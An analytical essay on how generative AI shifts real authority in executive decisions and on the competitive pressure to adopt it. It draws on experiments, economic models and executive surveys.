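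In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) compared a model's advice with discussion among colleagues. They showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and asked each to forecast the price one month later. They then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

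Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that managers who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while discussion had made forecasts more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, and the discussion groups less likely. The researchers treated the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence. Çelebi gives no figures for the changes in accuracy or in the use of decimals. Decimals are a rough measure of confidence, since someone who copies a precise price from ChatGPT may be no surer of it than someone who rounds it.

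The result on accuracy depends heavily on how one share's price moved. The two groups started with similar average forecasts. The ChatGPT group then raised its average by $5.11 and the other group lowered its average by $2.20, so the ChatGPT group would have been closer if the final price had been more than about $1.46 above the starting average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT made the managers more optimistic than that it made them worse forecasters in general.

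There is some reason to expect the same error with other shares. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models project recent trends too far forward, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic on average, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. Nvidia's price had been climbing steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data to compare with the chart.

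Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that people in a group tone down extreme views because nobody wants to look naive. This helped with Nvidia, but a committee that lowers every optimistic forecast will sometimes turn down a good market. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from AI and how much from the lack of conversation, because each group had only one of the two. The researchers sensibly recommend consulting AI first and then debating its answer as a team, but they did not test this.

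### One person with AI against two people without

A larger experiment seems to point the other way. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues report on 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, who spent a day in 2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as the company's own early-stage teams do. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

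| | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well on average as pairs without it. Among people with AI, adding a colleague barely improved average quality. A colleague may still have helped to produce outstanding proposals. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, although this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

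The experiment also separated having ideas from choosing among them. Each person or pair produced five ideas, picked one and developed it. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. Random choice would give 20%. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every group, so the AI users' ideas do not seem to have been harder to tell apart. The AI users still produced better proposals, because their ideas were better overall.

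This makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. Forecasting a share price and picking the best of five ideas both require judgement, and people did better at both after talking to a colleague than after using AI. AI was a good substitute for a colleague when the task was to produce ideas. The comparison is suggestive at best, because how well people chose among ideas was not one of the study's two main preregistered questions.

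Most of the experiments on individuals found that AI advice raised confidence, but AI users at Procter & Gamble were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. One possible reason is that these participants were judging their rank among colleagues. They may have assumed that others had the same tool, or felt that the work was not fully theirs.

AI also changed what the pairs produced. Without it, their proposals tended to be either strongly technical or strongly commercial, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues read as a sign that one partner had dominated. With AI, most proposals fell in between. Both partners may have had more say, or both may have accepted the same balanced draft. The second explanation is hard to rule out because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences. The evidence that proposals made without AI split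 into technical and commercial groups is also thin. They scored 0.564 on a measure of such splitting, and a completely flat distribution scores 0.555.

The pairs met for a day to develop early ideas. They made no strategic decisions, and nobody had to give up a budget or close a department. In a management committee, the finance director and the head of sales disagree partly because they have different knowledge and partly because their goals conflict. An experiment with randomly matched partners and a shared task includes disagreement based on knowledge but little based on conflicting goals.

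### The case for keeping an argument going

In an essay in the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, James Evans says he thinks strategy depends on sustained disagreement. He cites older research which found that successful top management teams argue hard about substance while avoiding personal friction, and that companies often renew themselves through projects that challenge the official strategy. He thinks this is because people with different views notice different weak signals. At the greenhouse-heating firm, the finance director might notice customers paying late, and the head of service might notice more complaints about repairs. Each signal is easy to dismiss alone, and a firm with one dominant view of its problem will probably dismiss both.

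A single authoritative recommendation can prevent such an argument. A director who has noticed the repair complaints then has to defend their importance against a polished twelve-page case for Poland.

Evans finds support in the way recent models reason. He and his colleagues report that models trained only to reach correct answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, developed something like an internal debate without anyone programming it, and that harder problems produced more conflict. The parallel is interesting but weak evidence about committees, because a minute of internal debate in a model has almost no downside, while directors who spend a month arguing about a distributor may lose it.

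He proposes showing people the disagreement. In his team's experiments, even a single model that openly sided with or against the user's initial view made people much better at telling true information from false, and less confident. The greenhouse committee could have one model argue for Morocco and another for fixing the repair service, then read both cases before anyone asks for a recommendation.

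The main difficulty is that two copies of one model may generate strongly opposed arguments about Poland and Morocco that all assume the firm should expand, which makes the discussion look more thorough than it was. A staged argument also lacks some of what a human opponent brings. The head of service, for example, can phone three growers that afternoon and will still be objecting in March if the complaints continue. Staged arguments are therefore likely to be most useful for drawing out what the directors already know, and least useful as a substitute for debate when the directors have stopped disagreeing.

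### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) presents a simple model of how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. A boss has formal authority to choose among many projects, some of them disastrous. The boss investigates and, with probability E, learns which project is best. An adviser does the same with probability e. An informed boss picks the project he or she prefers. An uninformed boss accepts the adviser's favourite if the adviser is informed, because picking blindly would be too dangerous. If neither is informed, the firm does nothing.

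The adviser's favourite is therefore chosen with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a boss who relies on a human analyst has E = 0.6 and e = 0.5. AI then raises e to 0.95, and the boss puts in less effort, so E falls to 0.3.

| | With a human analyst | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The boss is informed and picks his or her own favourite | 60% | 30% |
| The adviser's favourite prevails | 20% | 66.5% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 20% | 3.5% |

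The boss signs every decision in both columns and keeps the post's legal duties, but real authority has moved to the adviser in about two thirds of cases. Better advice alone would have raised the adviser's share only from 20% to 38%. The rest of the increase comes from the boss investigating less.

That reaction is not necessarily laziness. Let B be the value to the boss of his or her own favourite, and αB the average value to the boss of the adviser's favourite, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far their goals agree. If the adviser has found nothing, a boss who investigates successfully gains B. If the adviser has found something, the boss gains only the improvement on the adviser's proposal, which is (1 − α)B. The expected gain from being informed is therefore

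(1 − e)B + e(1 − α)B = (1 − αe)B

This gain falls as e rises, so investigating becomes less worthwhile. With α = 0.71, it drops from 0.64B to 0.32B when e goes from 0.5 to 0.95. If the burden of each additional unit of effort is proportional to the effort already made, the boss's E also halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, as in the table.

The boss benefits, but mostly by saving time. The average value of the firm's decisions rises only from about 74% to 78% of the maximum, and that gain depends on the boss being right about α. If the adviser's favourite is actually worth only half as much as the boss's own, the same change in behaviour lowers the value of decisions from 70% to 63%. To break even, the adviser's favourite must be worth about 65% as much as the boss's own. A boss who slightly overestimates how well AI understands the firm's goals can therefore make worse decisions with a much better-informed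 adviser.

When the adviser fully shares the boss's goals, α is 1 and the gain from investigating falls to (1 − e)B, or 0.05B with AI. The boss then investigates very little and the adviser decides almost everything, but the results are as good as if the boss had chosen. When they share no goals, α is 0 and a better-informed adviser gives the boss no reason to investigate less. The boss therefore loses the most real authority where the loss seems to do the least harm. The loss still matters for human agency, because a boss who no longer investigates has no independent way to notice that the adviser's proposals have stopped suiting the firm.

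When the adviser is a language model, its consistent biases or the wishes of whoever writes the prompt can take the place of the adviser's own preferences. The theory's account of effort applies less well. Aghion and Tirole assume that advisers work harder when the boss rarely overrules them, which can make it worth giving them formal authority to encourage initiative. A model's effort doesn't depend on how often it is overruled, so this reason for delegating to it disappears. The firm's human analysts still need that encouragement, however, and may stop investigating if the chief executive always follows the AI's advice.

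These numbers are illustrative. No study appears to have measured E and e in real boardrooms before and after a firm adopted AI. Some executives may respond to better information by asking more questions.

### Who proposes and who checks

How much real authority moves also depends on how a firm divides work between people and AI. Firms can use one of four main arrangements or combine them.

| Arrangement | Example at the greenhouse firm | Main risk to human agency |
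|---|---|---|
| AI proposes and a person picks | The model recommends three countries and the committee chooses one | The committee never sees other options |
| A person proposes and AI checks | The committee drafts a plan for Morocco and the model criticises it | People ignore the criticism, or let it rewrite the plan |
| People and AI vote, and the firm combines the votes | Two directors and the model each vote yes or no on Morocco | The directors consult the model before voting, so it is counted more than once |
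| Full delegation | An AI agent negotiates the warehouse lease and signs it | People learn of the choice after it is binding |

Combining votes works well only if the votes are independent. Suppose that three directors each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority of them is then right 78.4% of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than any one director, but if all three follow it, the committee's accuracy falls to 75%. If the model instead takes one of the three votes, and the two remaining directors vote without seeing its answer, the majority is right 80.5% of the time. Directors in the same firm make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit of voting would be smaller. But the order still matters, and having directors vote before they see the model's answer takes no extra work.

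*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the other three arrangements in a bargaining game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model recommended a move that the player could accept, change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

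When asked what they would use in future, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Yet the delegate seemed to produce the best results. Groups without AI in an earlier study had captured 53.7% of the maximum gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

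Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". People who drafted their own offers tended to make small, even swaps, and when they edited the adviser's offers, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Using the delegate bypassed this caution.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The delegate's advantage is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three forms of help. The estimate also implies that groups using the delegate for about half of their offers captured about 62% of the possible gains, slightly more than the 59.5% that all-AI groups achieved in simulations, which suggests that luck played a part. Accepted offers that came from AI were about as good and as numerous in the adviser games as in the delegate games. The larger difference was in the offers people made without help, which were better in the delegate games. Zhu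 and colleagues think that the delegate's offers improved the market for everyone, but they acknowledge that skilled players may have preferred to make their own offers in those games.

The game also put checking at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the model used about ten of them. A board with three weeks to consider a proposal could check it far more thoroughly. The game counted only chips, so a fair-looking offer counted as a mistake, even though a similar offer in business might keep a supplier friendly for ten years.

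Players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged 70.6% of the time. Players who drafted an offer and then received coaching left their own offer unchanged 69.5% of the time. The first draft was therefore kept about seven times in ten whether the AI or the player wrote it, with the same model and the same right to overrule it. The coach presumably agreed with some of the players' drafts, which may explain part of this result. But if the pattern holds in firms, having people draft first could protect their real authority more than giving them a veto over an AI's draft.

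### An AI in charge of strategy

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks what would happen if AI led a firm's strategy. The paper is a thought experiment with no data, and it starts from what Gans calls a caricature, in which AI is better with plentiful data and people are better at judgement. It builds on a theory by the economist Eric van den Steen, who defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. A strategist helps a firm by improving individual decisions and by making them fit together. For example, a luxury brand needs a factory that can make small batches well.

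The strategist can work through control or influence. With control, its choice simply takes effect. With influence, it announces a choice, and the responsible manager follows it with probability ρ or otherwise uses his or her own judgement. If the strategist is right with probability s and the manager with probability m, an announcement leads to the right choice with probability ρs + (1 − ρ)m. Control would raise this to s, so the benefit of control is

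(1 − ρ)(s − m)

In Gans's example of organising a supply chain, where data are plentiful, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85% of the time. Giving the AI control therefore raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. In a second example, entering a new market, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, but the manager follows the AI's advice only 40% of the time, so giving it control raises accuracy by 6 points. These figures leave out the benefits of coordination, but they illustrate Gans's central result that an AI needs the least formal authority where it is most credible.

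Gans therefore suggests giving AI formal authority, with human oversight, mainly when it has enough knowledge to be useful but people do not yet trust it. As it proves reliable, it should need less formal authority. Gans also notes that an AI strategist could explain its reasoning to every regional manager at once, whereas a chief executive must pass the message through layers of management that distort it. Those layers also pass objections up, so a firm that bypassed them would need another way to hear bad news.

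Managers may trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose they would be right about market entry 60% of the time on their own, while AI is right only 55% of the time. If they follow AI 85% of the time because its papers are well written, their accuracy falls to about 56%, even though AI has no formal authority. The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave suggest that this is a realistic danger.

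Gans considers an AI that managers follow willingly a success because the firm has not had to force anyone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is the point at which real authority has moved furthest, without anyone having decided to move it. Both can be true, and a firm that records only formal powers will not see the change.

### Unclear ownership of AI decisions

Formal authority over decisions about AI is often unclear. In a Pearl Meyer consulting survey reported in *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026), only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes these decisions. Board members, who are further from the daily work, were more likely to say so (53%).

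Boards also care more than top executives about who owns AI decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that in an earlier Pearl Meyer survey, 45% of board members put clear executive ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in AI readiness, compared with 22% of top executives. According to *Briefing · June 28, 2026*, an online digest of business research, 90% of the boards in a Pearl Meyer survey of 108 people said that top executives own AI strategy, but only 32% of those executives agreed that they were collectively accountable. The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

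Two surveys suggest that many firms have created the post of chief AI officer without agreeing on what its holder may decide, though the surveys covered different companies. In one by IBM and Oxford Economics, summarised in the same digest, 76% of 2,000 chief executives said their company had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 chief executives and board members, found that fewer than 10% of either group thought a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy.

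These surveys cover adoption decisions, and they do not show that AI has shifted authority over anything else. Unclear ownership could still affect AI-assisted decisions indirectly. Somebody at the greenhouse firm has to choose the model, write its standing instructions and decide whether directors see its recommendation before or after they vote. If nobody is responsible for those choices, they fall to whoever sets up the software, who may not know that the choices affect which country the firm enters.

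## The pressure to keep up with competitors

Timing is part of the decision to adopt AI, and competitors often seem to determine it. For example, a rival announces an AI product, a director asks what the firm is doing about it, and the committee begins to discuss how soon to adopt AI before it has discussed whether to. The committee then stops treating waiting as an option, although nobody has argued against it.

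Most of the evidence on this pressure concerns decisions about whether to adopt AI. Time pressure can also affect decisions made with AI, because managers with less time have less chance to check its advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a chatbot made up for a lack of time only when its advice was right.

### Four sources of pressure

Suppose a rival of the greenhouse-heating firm uses AI agents to design heating systems and sends growers a quotation within a day, while the firm takes a week. The firm's committee could feel pressed to buy similar AI agents for four reasons.

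| Source of pressure | How it might sound in the committee | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A real disadvantage | "We lost three orders last month because we quoted late" | Growers say they chose the rival for its repair service |
| Learning from others | "Four competitors have bought this, so they must know something" | The four turn out to have copied one another |
| Imitation for legitimacy | "A serious company has an AI strategy" | Customers and banks stop expecting one |
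| Demands from investors or the board | "The shareholders will ask about this in March" | The shareholders accept a reasoned delay |

Of these remarks, only the one about lost orders is direct evidence about the firm's own business, and somebody can check it by phoning three growers. The difference matters for human agency because a director who wants the system to fix late quotations can say what would count against buying it, while one who wants it because serious companies have one probably can't. In a real meeting people mix these reasons, and they are likely to present all of them as competitive disadvantage, which sounds the most businesslike.

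### Copying other firms

Copying a competitor can be sensible, because the competitor may know something useful. But in 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a whole group can make the wrong choice when everyone sensibly copies others, which they called an informational cascade.

Suppose nobody knows whether the quotation system is worth buying, and a firm's own trial gives the right answer two times in three. Firms decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier firms chose but not what their trials found. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own trial. If the first two firms buy, a third firm whose trial went badly has two good signs against one bad one, so it should buy too, and so should every firm after it. Because these later firms would have bought whatever their trials had found, their purchases add no evidence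 that the system is worth buying, though they seem to.

If the system is in fact worthless, the first two trials are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise the two choices cancel out and the next two firms start afresh. The chance that the industry ends up buying a worthless system is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

A firm that relied on its own trial would be wrong 33% of the time, so following the others is rational. But if fifty firms had pooled their trial results, the majority result would have been wrong less than 1% of the time. When firms follow one another in a cascade, most of what they collectively know goes unused. The cascade is also fragile, because a single published trial can be enough to make the next firm consider its own results again.

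A firm's beliefs about its competitors depend on which statistic it has read. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Neither figure shows how many makers of heating equipment have changed the way they work. A committee that hears "nine in ten" may think its firm is the last to adopt AI when most of the nine have only bought chatbot subscriptions.

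Firms also copy one another to look respectable. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They copy organisations that seem successful when they are unsure what to do, and they adopt what regulators, funders and professional bodies expect. The rapid spread of chief AI officers that IBM (2026) found could be an example. Many firms seem to have created the post without agreeing on what its holder may decide, which fits imitation better than need. The speed alone doesn't prove imitation, because better AI could have made many firms need the post at the same time.

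### Two firms that would rather take their time

A real disadvantage can trap firms even if none of them copies another. Suppose the greenhouse firm and its rival can each either deliberate, by testing a system for six months before committing, or rush, by buying it now. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of euros, with the greenhouse firm's first.

| | Rival deliberates | Rival rushes |
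|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse firm deliberates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Greenhouse firm rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The greenhouse firm and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival deliberates, the firm earns 4 by rushing and 3 by deliberating. If the rival rushes, the firm earns 2 by rushing and 1 by deliberating. Rushing is better either way, and the rival has the same payoffs, so both rush and earn 2, although they would each have earned 3 if both had deliberated.

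Now suppose that a lone rusher earns only 2.5, because a system that nobody has tested designs some heating badly and the growers complain. A firm that expects its rival to deliberate now does best by deliberating too. Both deliberating is stable, but so is both rushing, because a firm that waits while its rival rushes still earns only 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. What each firm does depends on how much it trusts the other. If p is the probability that the rival will deliberate, the greenhouse firm expects

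- 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from deliberating
- 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p from rushing

Deliberating is better when p is above two thirds. In the original game, rushing was worth 2 + 2p, always 1 more than deliberating, so rushing was better at any level of trust.

Reassurance can therefore help in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, news that the rival is running a six-month trial could raise p from 50% to 80% and change the greenhouse firm's decision. A committee can find out which game it thinks it is in by asking whether it would rush even if it were certain that its rival would not.

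Even in the stag hunt, a firm's promise to wait is weak reassurance. A firm that secretly plans to rush earns 2.5 if its rival waits and 2 if its rival rushes, so it also wants the rival to wait and would make the same promise as an honest firm. A visible commitment, such as a published trial with a closing date, is more convincing because it would be harder to fake.

Both games also assume that deliberation is good for the firms. If the system works well and a delay only loses orders, both firms might earn 3.5 by rushing, and there would be no trap. The figures leave out the growers, who may prefer that the two firms race to quote faster. An agreement between competitors to slow down could also break competition law.

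### Repeated choices and outside rewards

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews research on such dilemmas. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races between states as both prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. The psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded from experiments that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to think others will too. Players can also sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly, care enough about the future and can punish a defector.

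In the two-firm game, restraint lasts only if the firms care enough about future profit. Suppose that they face the same choice every year, and that if either rushes, both rush from then on. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. A firm that rushes gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). The loss outweighs the gain if δ is above one half. If the rival takes two years to notice the rush, δ has to be above about 0.71. Restraint is therefore harder when firms adopt AI inside their own design departments, where rivals can't see it, and harder still when they believe that whoever is ahead next year will keep the market for good.

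The chief executive's payoffs can also differ from the firm's. In the stag hunt, suppose that the board and the press reward being first, and that this reward is worth 1 to the chief executive on top of the firm's result. Rushing alone is then worth 3.5 to the chief executive, which is more than the 3 from mutual patience. The chief executive is back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the firm's payoffs haven't changed.

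There is some evidence of such rewards. In BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), half of 640 chief executives said their job security depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports that more than half of the other executives thought the chief executive or the board should resign if a poor AI strategy cost the company market share. Nobody seems to have asked whether a chief executive should resign over a failed AI investment that competitors had also made. But a company that spends too much on AI may also miss its earnings targets and anger investors, as the trade news site CIO Dive points out.

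Chief executives pass this pressure on to their technology executives. CIO Dive (2026) reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which four in five felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the business with AI. In the same survey, 11% felt prepared for the scale of AI agents they expected to deploy over the following year. In 70% of the organisations, teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track, and two thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. These executives are formally responsible for adoption decisions that other people are making.

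### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma among many firms. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps all the savings. But the workers were also customers, and when they spend less, every firm in the market loses sales.

Suppose a task costs €100 in wages and €60 with AI, and a worker who loses the task spends €50 less in the market. If two equal firms share the market, each bears €25 of the lost spending. A firm that automates one task therefore saves €40 and loses €25 in sales, a gain of €15, whatever the other firm does. But if both automate, each saves €40 and loses €50, so each is €10 worse off. With ten firms, each would bear only €5 of the spending lost through its own automation, so it would have even more reason to automate.

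In the full model, automation gets harder as a firm does more of it, so firms need not automate everything. Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the spending lost per task, N the number of firms and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. Then

- each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks
- the share that would maximise the firms' joint profits is (s − ℓ)/k

If AI costs 30% of the wage, workers replace 30% of their lost income and people spend half of their income in the market, then each automated task saves the firm 70% of the wage (s) and reduces spending in the market by 35% of the wage (ℓ). Two firms would automate 1.5 times as much as is best for them jointly, and a very large number of firms would automate twice as much. Talking to each other would not help, because each firm gains by automating even if it believes that the others will hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas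 find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. A tax on profits does not affect the decision, because it reduces the gains from automating and from not automating by the same proportion.

In this model, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so it would automate just as much if none of them used AI. The model explains how adoption decisions that each make sense could add up to a bad result even if no firm fears falling behind, but it doesn't explain why executives might feel rushed.

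The result also depends heavily on the assumption about spending. People who make greenhouse boilers don't buy them, so in that industry ℓ is close to zero and the trap disappears. The theory therefore fits the economy as a whole better than it fits a single industry. Its conclusion also reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, because firms would then automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this, but note that displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses of earnings.

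In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Whether or not he was right, he was inviting other firms to do the same. Block's cuts were not typical at the time, since more than 90% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* had seen no effect of AI on employment at their own firms.

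### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people choose between speed and safety. The analysis covered 338 people, recruited through Prolific, who played companies developing a technology.

The participants competed in pairs. In each round, each player chose a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and gave a larger immediate reward. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For players who chose only unsafe steps, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then stop after any round, so nobody knew when it would end.

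The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers decided on after seeing those results.

In that analysis, people were more likely to take an unsafe step if their rival had just taken one. The odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who was level in the race and had just played safe. The evidence that players take more risks when they are behind is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were behind took more unsafe steps, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken an unsafe step against a safe rival, the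 estimates were reversed, with those who were ahead taking more risks.

The effect of being behind is also hard to separate from the effect of having a reckless rival, because a player could fall behind only if the rival had taken more unsafe steps. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and do not show that one player's move caused the next.

The race also differed slightly from the two-firm game. In a single round, two players who both chose unsafe steps earned 2 points each, while two safe players earned 1 each, but the danger came at the end of the race. Over an average race, two consistently safe players would have earned about 59 points each, much more than two consistently unsafe players could expect when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

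None of the participants had a real company at stake, as an executive would, and each decided alone in a short online game. Still, the result about rivals suggests that people respond more to what a competitor does than to how dangerous the race is. If managers behave the same way, seeing a competitor act cautiously could calm them as easily as seeing it rush could alarm them.

### What executives say about their motives

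The best-known figure on motives comes from IBM (2025), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives with Oxford Economics between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. Many chief executives therefore seem to be doing something they wouldn't recommend, as one would expect in either of the two-firm games.

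Mousicos (2025) overstated the finding by reporting it under the headline *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM*. The 64% is a share of chief executives and doesn't measure how much of their spending the fear explains. The statement also refers to "some technologies", which may not include AI. IBM's 2026 release has another 64%, the share of chief executives comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

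The share of chief executives who report pressure to keep up on AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. BCG asked chief executives to choose the statement that best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. The share who chose feeling pressured to act or risk falling behind was 26% in the United Kingdom, 23% in the United States, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. Yet IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation* reports that 69% of Indian chief executives invested in some technologies for fear of falling behind, and IBM's *2025 CEO study* gives 62% for the United Kingdom and Ireland. The surveys also rank the countries differently, with India above the United Kingdom in IBM's results and far below it in BCG's.

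The most likely explanation is that people can be confident and afraid at the same time. An Indian chief executive who expects AI to pay off and worries about rivals would agree with IBM's statement, but would probably choose the confident option in BCG's survey. BCG's national samples were also small. Its conclusion that chief executives in Asia act on value while those in the West act on pressure therefore needs better evidence.

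Newer surveys suggest that the worry is growing. *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* (Davison, 2026) reports a Cisco survey in which 67% of chief executives worried that they were underinvesting in AI, up from 57% a year earlier, and 64% regarded adoption as mandatory. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026), 65% feared that a lack of investment was making their business miss opportunities. Cisco sells AI equipment, and IBM and BCG sell advice on AI investment.

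BCG also reports that 94% of organisations would go on investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026. If results disappointed, 6% of respondents planned to pull back, 24% planned to spend more, and 70% chose "Stay the course/make strategic changes". That last option covers both firms that would carry on regardless and firms that would rethink the whole plan, so the 94% figure is poor evidence of stubbornness.

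### Language models playing firms

A firm may use a language model to help decide whether to adopt AI. It would be useful to know whether models add to the competitive pressure by treating rivals' adoption of AI as a reason to adopt it.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that is indirectly relevant to competitive pressure. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, made decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 simulated days. The firms took their peers' adoption of AI into account when deciding whether to act. The study tested whether insurance against AI failures would speed up adoption, and in the simulation it did. On average over three runs, 84% of firms had adopted AI by the end with insurance, compared with 75% without it.

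The simulation can't show that real AI advice pushes firms to follow one another, because the researchers built peer influence into it. They drew on the theory of information cascades, giving the model information about other firms' adoption and making some firms more sensitive to it than others. The model also made the decisions itself, with no manager to question them, and it was far less capable than the models an executive would consult in late 2026.

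Researchers could easily test this directly by describing the greenhouse firm to several current models, adding in half the cases that two competitors have bought the quotation system, and comparing the recommendations. Some change would be reasonable, since the purchases are some evidence that the system is useful. But if the recommendation changed just as much when the researchers added that the competitors had bought it without running any trials, the model would be recommending imitation.

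### Too fast or too slowly

There is also a serious case that firms move too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

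An executive who dismissed AI as hype in early 2025 was therefore wrong about what it would soon be able to do. But Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. The revenue figure is also ambiguous, because it counts what customers spend on AI and would rise just as fast if many of them were buying out of fear of falling behind.

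*The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, presents Ryan McManus's argument that companies outside the leading AI laboratories need to speed up. McManus heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors. He says some companies lack skilled people, while others are cautious or protecting themselves as competitors move ahead. He also runs a business that advises boards on AI, and he offers little evidence that slow firms have lost money.

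The commentary's main example is about haste. The carmaker Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems, intending them to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired veterans to train the systems and mentor younger staff. Ford has since returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings. It may have rushed, or it may have learned something by starting early that a more patient rival still has to learn.

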